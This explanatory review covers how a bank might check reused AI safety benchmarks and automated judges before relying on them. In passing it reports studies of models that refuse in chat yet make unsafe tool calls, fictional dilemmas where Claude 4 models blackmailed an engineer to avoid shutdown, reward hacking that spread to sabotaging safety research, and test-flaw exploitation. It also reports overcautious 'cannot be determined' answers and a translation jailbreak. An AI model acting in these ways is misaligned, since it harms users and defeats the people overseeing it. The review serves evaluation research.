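Instructions inside a scaffold can change a score as much as its structure does. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of steps the same and made the review instructions stricter. Compared with direct use, aggressive checks for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six models, by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral Large 2. The models became too cautious, and the share of "cannot be determined" responses to questions whose passage did contain the answer rose from 9% to 32%. Aggressive checks for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, though Opus gained only 0.4 points. If a bank adds a strict reviewer, its assistant could tell customers it can't determine their interest rate even when the rate is in the document it was given.

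Scoring programs written for short answers can also fail on the longer text that agents produce. In a trial of commercial agent software, Gringras's program looked for a single capital letter and took the "I" in "I can determine that" for the model's answer. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers. It had contributed to a 48-point gap between two products, which shrank to 15 points after a correction. According to an earlier post about the project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, three government AI institutes got different results from the same mathematics test on the same model, and traced the difference to how they extracted answers and how much text they allowed.

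### Is there such a thing as an overall safety score?

If a model's safety depends on the benchmark and the scaffold, averaging over several of each might still reveal which models are safer in general. The generalizability coefficient, G, measures how well such an average does this. It resembles the ICC, with models in place of responses, and benchmarks and set-ups in place of raters. With four benchmarks and four set-ups (direct use and the three scaffolds), the standard formula is

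G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × set-up)/4 + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(rest)/16)

V(model) is the variance in the models' general safety. V(model × benchmark) measures how much a model's standing depends on the benchmark, and V(model × set-up) does the same for set-ups. A benchmark that is hard for every model doesn't lower G, because it leaves the comparison between models unchanged. G is 1 if the average ranks models by their general safety alone, and 0 if it reflects only the choice of benchmarks and set-ups.

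Gringras estimates G at 0.251 and V(model) at about 0.00069, so the models' general safety has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Together, these estimates imply that the particular mix of benchmarks and set-ups adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points to each model's average. A model that leads by five points on these four benchmarks could easily trail on four others. Adding benchmarks reduces this error in the same way as adding raters. With 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups, Gringras projects a G of 0.51, which is still rather low for deciding whether to release a model.

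The 95% interval for G is wide, from 0 to 0.879, mainly because the calculation uses only five models. The estimate also depends heavily on which tests are averaged, and rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test. Nobody should rely on this overall safety score without better evidence, though the study doesn't show that such scores are worthless.

People still cite earlier versions of the study, which reported a G of exactly zero. According to the post, no overall score built from these tests has any reliability, although its own interval extended to 0.752. In the revised paper, dated October 1, 2026, G is still zero for the data before exclusions. Those data included 2,000 sycophancy answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro that Gringras had attributed to Gemini 3 Pro. The difference between multiple-choice and open answers on BBQ also fell from 16.2 points to 4.8 in the revision, so it is worth checking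 which version a quoted result comes from.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Gringras's scaffolds could only produce text. An agent may refuse a request in chat but carry it out when it can call tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text*, using five open models and mock tools for finance, health care, education and law, such as one that starts a bank transfer. Each model received 384 harmful requests as ordinary chat and again with tools available. A tool call counted as unsafe under fixed rules, for example if it skipped a required approval.

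| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call when given tools | Unsafe call among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

Qwen had almost the best refusal rate in chat and the worst record with tools. Across the five models, the rank correlation between safety in chat and safety with tools is about −0.1, though that estimate is very uncertain with so few models. A bank choosing among them by their chat refusals could have ended up with Qwen. Command R's good record with tools partly reflects how rarely it used them. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of legitimate requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

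The chat requests never mentioned tools, while the other versions named specific ones, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities. Some unsafe calls may therefore come from the hint about which tool to use. Compared with neutral instructions, instructions with safety reminders lowered the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

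These are fairly small models, but Cartagena and Teixeira found a more striking version of the problem in six stronger ones. Sometimes a model made the forbidden tool call and then refused in its final answer in the same conversation. One model queried patient records and exported a document while writing that it had to follow data protection rules. Even with safety reminders, this happened 219 times in roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%, and someone who read only the final answers would have counted all of them as refusals.

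A low rate of such contradictions isn't necessarily good news, because a model that never refuses can't contradict itself. Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocks forbidden calls. It reduced leaks of personal information, but the models attempted the calls just as often. A bank could use software like this to protect its customers, but the resulting lack of damage wouldn't be evidence that the model is safe.

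Training a model to refuse harmful requests in writing doesn't reliably make it refuse them when it can use tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several open models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers. Three combinations of model and training method showed some evidence that the refusals carried over to tool use without harming normal behaviour. Two other models stopped using tools even for harmless requests, and another produced the same tool-call text over and over. The experiment was a small pilot with one random seed, so it can't show how often the training would work.

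### What safety training carries over

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, found the same gap between chat and agentic tasks. It studied models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave more widely, for example by sabotaging safety research. According to Gringras, safety training in a chat format didn't prevent the misbehaviour in agentic tasks, and tests with chat-like prompts failed to detect it. The test prompts resembled those used in safety training, so good results were weak evidence of how the models would behave in other settings.

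*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar failure at Anthropic to missing training data. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training was chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas like those in the test reduced its misbehaviour on the test without making it much safer in general. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour lowered the rate from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to 3%, and a larger set of those lowered it to about 1%. But Kutasov and colleagues report that training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The training therefore made the test less useful for finding problems.

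Better results came from very different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice, with no tools and no threat to the model. These examples matched the best result on the original test with about 3 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 85 million, and did best in the audits. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

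Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training also helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. This is encouraging because it suggests training doesn't have to imitate every situation in which people will use the model.

The scores on the original test may overstate how well the advice method works, because the researchers tried many training sets and picked the ones that did well. The audits are better evidence, although they are Anthropic's own, a language model carries them out, and the experiments mostly used older models. Before relying on a published score, a bank could reasonably ask whether the developer had trained the model on cases similar to those in the benchmark.

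### People who leave things out

Benchmarks usually give a model all the facts it needs, but real users often don't. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. In its summary of the study, the revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that people who used one of three language models were no better than a control group at choosing the right care, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. The models did well on their own, but users gave them incomplete information and had trouble using their suggestions.

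The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it less clearly. Medical expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed strongly on its own.

The model may also say less to some users than to others. In IatroBench, another experiment Gringras mentions, all five models that could be compared gave less information to a patient describing a case than to a physician describing the same one. A bank that has its own advisers test its assistant could overestimate it, because advisers know which facts to mention and may get fuller answers.

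Testing with real people is slow, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients didn't predict the failures they saw with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human users of AI agents on the same tasks. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the results. The simulated users were also more polite and asked more questions than people did. They were particularly poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the disparities grew with the speakers' age.

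Simulated users can also make mistakes, such as giving an agent the wrong date for a flight. If the agent then books the wrong flight, the failure shows little about its ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* shows how to find such errors in the records of an airline customer service benchmark. Flawed and ambiguous tasks on that benchmark had caused a measure of consistent success to understate what leading agents could do by nearly 50%.

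### The same test in another language

A bank that translates its test cases for customers in several countries may not get similar results in each language. Rankings on translated exams held up well in *Gold vs. Translation*, but safety scores have transferred less well. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), which introduces safety tests in Albanian, reports that in 2023 researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data. It also describes XSafety, a later benchmark in ten languages, on which all four models tested gave significantly more unsafe answers outside English. These models are now old, and the results don't show whether their safety rankings changed between languages.

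Recent papers disagree about how well safety training in English carries over to other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites studies in which English training improved refusals in other languages, but says that researchers heavily dispute this for languages with little data. A model may have learned to recognise harm itself, or only the English phrases that tend to signal it. Literally translated tests can't easily distinguish the two, because they leave out the metaphors and coded language that local speakers would use. They also leave out any categories of harm that the original tests lack. For example, a Chinese safety benchmark includes kinds of political sensitivity and misinformation that English ones don't, according to *AlbanianLLMSafety*.

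A model's weak language skills can also distort its score. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that when a model writes poorly in a language, its bad grammar may be mistaken for unsafe behaviour in an open-ended test. The paper therefore compares the probabilities the model assigns to several fixed answers, instead of having it write its own. This solves the grammar problem, but fixed options can produce different scores from open answers. In Gringras's experiment, sycophancy was the property whose score changed most between the two formats, by almost 20 points in English alone. A bank whose customers write freely in Albanian would still need an Albanian speaker to read some of the model's answers.

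## How can an evaluation be checked before reuse?

The bank can test the chatbot company's evaluation on a sample of its own assistant's conversations. A reasonable check has seven steps:

1. Write down the claim that the score has to support, for example that fewer than 2% of the assistant's answers about loans are unsafe.
2. Ask financial advisers, compliance staff and complaint handlers to add missing harms to the failure taxonomy and rewrite definitions that don't fit the bank.
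3. Draw real conversations from the assistant's logs, or from a supervised trial if it hasn't launched yet.
4. Have at least two people who know the field label each conversation in a sample, without seeing the automated judge's verdicts.
5. Compare the labels with the verdicts to estimate recall and the false positive rate again.
6. Reset the threshold.
7. Repeat the check on a schedule, and whenever the model, its instructions or the bank's products change.

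### The claim and the labels

The bank starts with the claim it wants to make, because the claim determines what it has to measure. To estimate the share of unsafe answers, the bank must know the judge's error rates. To show that one assistant is safer than another, it mainly needs a judge that makes similar errors on both.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report the claim, the exact system they tested and how they checked the result. In one example, the independent evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The bank should likewise read some of the answers its judge passed.

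A claim based on a test shouldn't go beyond what the test measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many safety metrics are only proxies for the actual risk. A test of answers can support a claim about unsafe answers, but not about how much money customers will lose.

The bank's experts may have to find the gaps in the taxonomy themselves. In the review by Yu and colleagues, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a statement of the risks they leave out.

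Raters checking an automated judge shouldn't see its verdicts, which can influence their labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own check, where the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

### How many conversations to label

Suppose the bank expects a recall of about 0.8 and wants to know the true figure to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives the number of unsafe cases it needs:

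n = 1.96² × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) / 0.1² = 61.5, or 62 cases

If 5% of conversations are unsafe, the bank has to label about 61.5 / 0.05 = 1,230 randomly drawn conversations to find about 62 unsafe ones. If only 1% are unsafe, it has to label about 6,150. Halving the margin of error to 0.05 would quadruple both numbers.

The 1,230 conversations would also include nearly 1,170 safe ones, enough to estimate a 5% false positive rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the effort therefore goes into measuring recall.

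The bank would need even more test cases to measure recall separately for each type of harm. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested safety classifiers on 100 harmful cases per category. When one classifier caught 85% of the cases in a category, the 95% confidence interval was still 77% to 91%.

*Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health* recommends a much smaller sample of at least 100 local clinical notes, labelled by two clinicians with a kappa of 0.70 or more. It also advises setting the required performance in advance, such as a recall of at least 0.85 for safety-critical signs of self-harm. But if 5% of notes contain such signs, 100 notes will include only about five. A model that finds all five could still have a true recall of about 0.5, so 100 notes are too few to establish that it meets the target.

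### Cheaper samples and their biases

Labelling only the conversations the judge has flagged gives a good estimate of precision but not of recall. Evaluators may still be inclined to do this because flagged conversations are much more likely to be unsafe.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of sample can matter. They labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and compared its own moderation system with language models given its policy. The table shows three of their samples, each with 1,000 posts.

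| Sample | Share unsafe | Recall of Bluesky's system | Recall of Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Unflagged posts most similar to flagged ones | 34.6% | 0 | 0.87 |
| Posts Bluesky had flagged | 83.7% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Bluesky's system has perfect recall in the last row only because it selected the sample. Gemini didn't select it, but its recall there was still much higher than on random posts, probably because harm that one system detects tends to be easy for others to detect. The figure for random posts is rough because only about 25 of them were unsafe, and the true recall could be from about 0.5 to 0.8.

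Searching for posts similar to flagged ones found about 13 times as many unsafe posts per label as random sampling did. The method works well for a bank collecting examples of missed harm, but it gives a poor estimate of recall because it can't find harm that looks unlike anything the system has flagged before.

The bank could instead sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately and weight the results. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations are unsafe, and the judge flags 875, including 400 of the unsafe ones. If the bank labels 300 flagged conversations and 500 unflagged ones, it should find five or six of the 100 unsafe conversations that the judge missed. Finding five would give an estimated recall of about 0.81, but by chance the bank might find two and estimate 0.92, or find ten and estimate 0.69. A simple random sample of 800 would be slightly more precise because it would include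 more unflagged conversations.

Oversampling conversations that scored just below the threshold helps more, because misses are more likely there. If the bank labels one in five of these, each labelled conversation has to count as five in the estimate. The bank still needs to label a random sample of conversations with very low scores, or it won't find the harmful ones among them.

### Correcting the flagged rate

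The standard correction for a judge's errors, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, is the earlier formula for the share flagged, solved for the true share. Specificity is the share of safe cases that the judge passes, or 1 minus the false positive rate:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of the assistant's answers. If its specificity is 0.95 and its recall is 0.8, the share that should be flagged is 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9%. But if recall has fallen to 0.5 in the new domain, that share is 0.07 / 0.45, or about 16%. A bank that uses the chatbot company's recall of 0.8 would then report only a little over half of the true share.

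The estimate is even more sensitive to specificity. If specificity were 0.90 and recall 0.8, the true share would be only about 3%. A five-point fall in specificity lowers the estimate about as much as a thirty-point fall in recall raises it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to automated judges and add a confidence interval. They show that the correction remains unbiased under label shift, where the judge's recall and specificity stay the same, but a new domain may well change both. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) also describes limits of the correction in its own data. With 48 labelled cases per system, the corrected difference between two systems could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. More labels would narrow that range, but the correction would still assume that error rates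 measured on one set of cases apply to another.

The correction can also fail. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when recall and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of specificity came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates based on it were negative.

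If a judge flags nothing, its results can't be corrected to estimate the true defect rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught about a fifth of the types of defect in a commercial agent's conversations. In the paper's rough illustration, a flagged rate of 10% could mean that 29% to 56% of cases are defective, and a flagged rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

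If the bank has just labelled 1,230 random conversations, it doesn't need the correction, because it can count the unsafe ones directly. If 5% are unsafe, the margin of error is about 1.2 points. Using the same labels to correct the judge's flags would give a margin of about 1.7 points, even with unlimited conversations for the judge to score. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. The correction is more useful in later months, when the bank has new flags but no new labels, as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed.

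### Resetting the threshold

The bank should set its threshold according to how many wrong flags its reviewers can handle. If they can handle wrong flags on 5% of safe conversations, the bank can set the threshold so that 5% of its labelled safe conversations score above it. It should then measure recall on other labelled conversations, since a threshold tends to perform better on the cases used to set it.

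*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) shows how much thresholds can affect a choice between classifiers. At default settings, the paper's classifier and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general language model that had read the same policy, had almost the same F1 on users' requests (88.8% and 88.5%). When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, the paper's classifier caught 78.6% of harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores tended to cluster near 0 or 1, so a stricter threshold also removed many correct flags.

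The comparison favours the developers' classifier, because they trained it on that policy and built the test themselves. But they tell users to treat the default threshold as a starting point and to choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations.

### When to repeat the check

The bank can't assume that the benchmark's developers will keep it current. Li and colleagues found that only one of the five developers they interviewed regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. The other four had no plans to do so. One of those four had meant to but never learned whether anybody was using the benchmark, and another had trouble getting new data.

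The developers expected the meaning of safety to change over time and between settings, but they worried more about test questions leaking into training data and about tests on which every model now does well. The one developer who made regular updates gave each dataset an estimated expiry date, because models soon learn published prompts.

Benchmark developers in industry told Li and colleagues that they didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate the safety of their own products. They used red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, and kept changing their tests as they learned more. Outsiders can seldom examine these internal tests, so the researchers want companies to publish descriptions of their methods. The researchers recruited participants mainly through their own contacts and social media, so other developers may work differently.

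Some changes should trigger a new check immediately. The guide to behavioural health notes treats any change to a deployed prompt as a significant system update. Between full checks, the bank could label 100 random conversations a month. After a year, these would nearly make up a full sample, though averaging the results over the year could hide a sudden drop in recall.

### Developers with data from several domains

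A developer with labelled data from several domains can estimate how well its judge will transfer before any bank tries it. In leave-one-domain-out validation, the developer trains the judge and chooses its threshold on all but one domain, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. The aneurysm researchers left out one study at a time, and PolicyGuard's developers left out one kind of website at a time.

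Suppose a developer has five domains and leaves each one out in turn, and recall on the omitted domain is 0.86, 0.82, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.59. The average is 0.76, but a 95% prediction interval for a sixth domain runs from about 0.44 to 1. The developer should publish all five results, because the average would probably overstate recall for a bank whose use resembles the worst domain.

Holding back random cases from every domain is easier than holding back a whole domain, but it doesn't test performance on a new domain. Pham and colleagues added policies from one benchmark's training set to their classifier's training data. The classifier's score on that benchmark's test cases rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on two other benchmarks barely changed. A developer who tested only on held-back cases from the first benchmark would have overestimated how much the new training data helped elsewhere.

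The method also overstates performance if the developer sees how the judge did on the missing domain and then rewrites the rubric to suit it. If all five domains are kinds of public chat, good results are weak evidence of how the judge would perform at a bank. Developers will usually train the final judge on all five domains, so the results describe their way of building judges more than the judge they release.

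### Classifiers that read a custom policy

A bank could avoid retraining by using a classifier that takes a written policy as input along with each case. PolicyGuard applied simple rules well on unfamiliar websites, but adding financial categories to older classifiers' instructions helped little.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends these classifiers for harms that are new or changing, for subtle domains, and for developers who have few labelled examples and can tolerate slower answers. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model gave the right label under every policy in 46.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model it was trained from. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

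In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle longer policies. They paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies, and models had to identify exactly which rules the conversation broke. The table shows how often models got the whole set right.

| | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Also in invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16 | 29 | 33 |
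| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This standard is strict: a model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 16 right in 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%. GPT-5.5's drop from 54.0% to 35.3% may therefore be mostly due to the larger number of rules. The drop to 12.9% is too large for that explanation, so the unfamiliar terminology probably made the rules harder to judge.

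The smaller, specialised model nearly always failed when it had to read a full policy with exceptions, but did much better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context. A bank could do the same, though it would have to run the model once for every rule.

In the Bluesky study, Llama Guard 4's F1 on random posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24 when it used Bluesky's policy instead of its own taxonomy, but the general model it was based on scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a classifier designed to read custom policies, caught 96% of unsafe posts but flagged about a third of all posts. Gemini 3.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.60. Majumdar and colleagues also found that detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, so a bank should write out its exceptions instead of just naming the harms. The results may be less relevant to a text-only assistant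 because the posts could include images.

Results on financial policies are more encouraging. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.84 for custom policies on finance and 0.86 for custom policies on tax. F1 ranged from 0.72 to 1.00 on five other scenarios, including a book publisher and a language-learning service.

A strong general model with a detailed policy seems a better starting point than a safety classifier with a fixed taxonomy, but the bank needs labelled conversations to find out how often the model misapplies the rules.

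### What rules and guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires something similar for high-risk systems. Under Article 10, their data sets must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 10*, this applies to testing data as well as training data. Under paragraph 6, reproduced in *Article 10 data and data governance*, it applies to testing data even if the developer didn't train a model.

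Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* explains that, under the Act, regulators should presume a provider meets this requirement if it has trained and tested its system on data that reflect the setting of use. The separate requirements for accuracy and robustness still apply.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems. It doesn't address the reuse of safety benchmarks, and it sets no minimum recall or sample size. A bank's lending model would probably have to comply because credit assessment is a high-risk use, but an assistant that only explains savings accounts might not.

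These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products.

In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Li and colleagues welcome such efforts and suggest that NIST could also collect feedback from benchmark users and pass it on to the developers.

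*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends validating a model locally before clinical use, with representative patients, languages, specialties and workflows. It also advises hospitals to monitor deployed systems for errors, drift and version changes.
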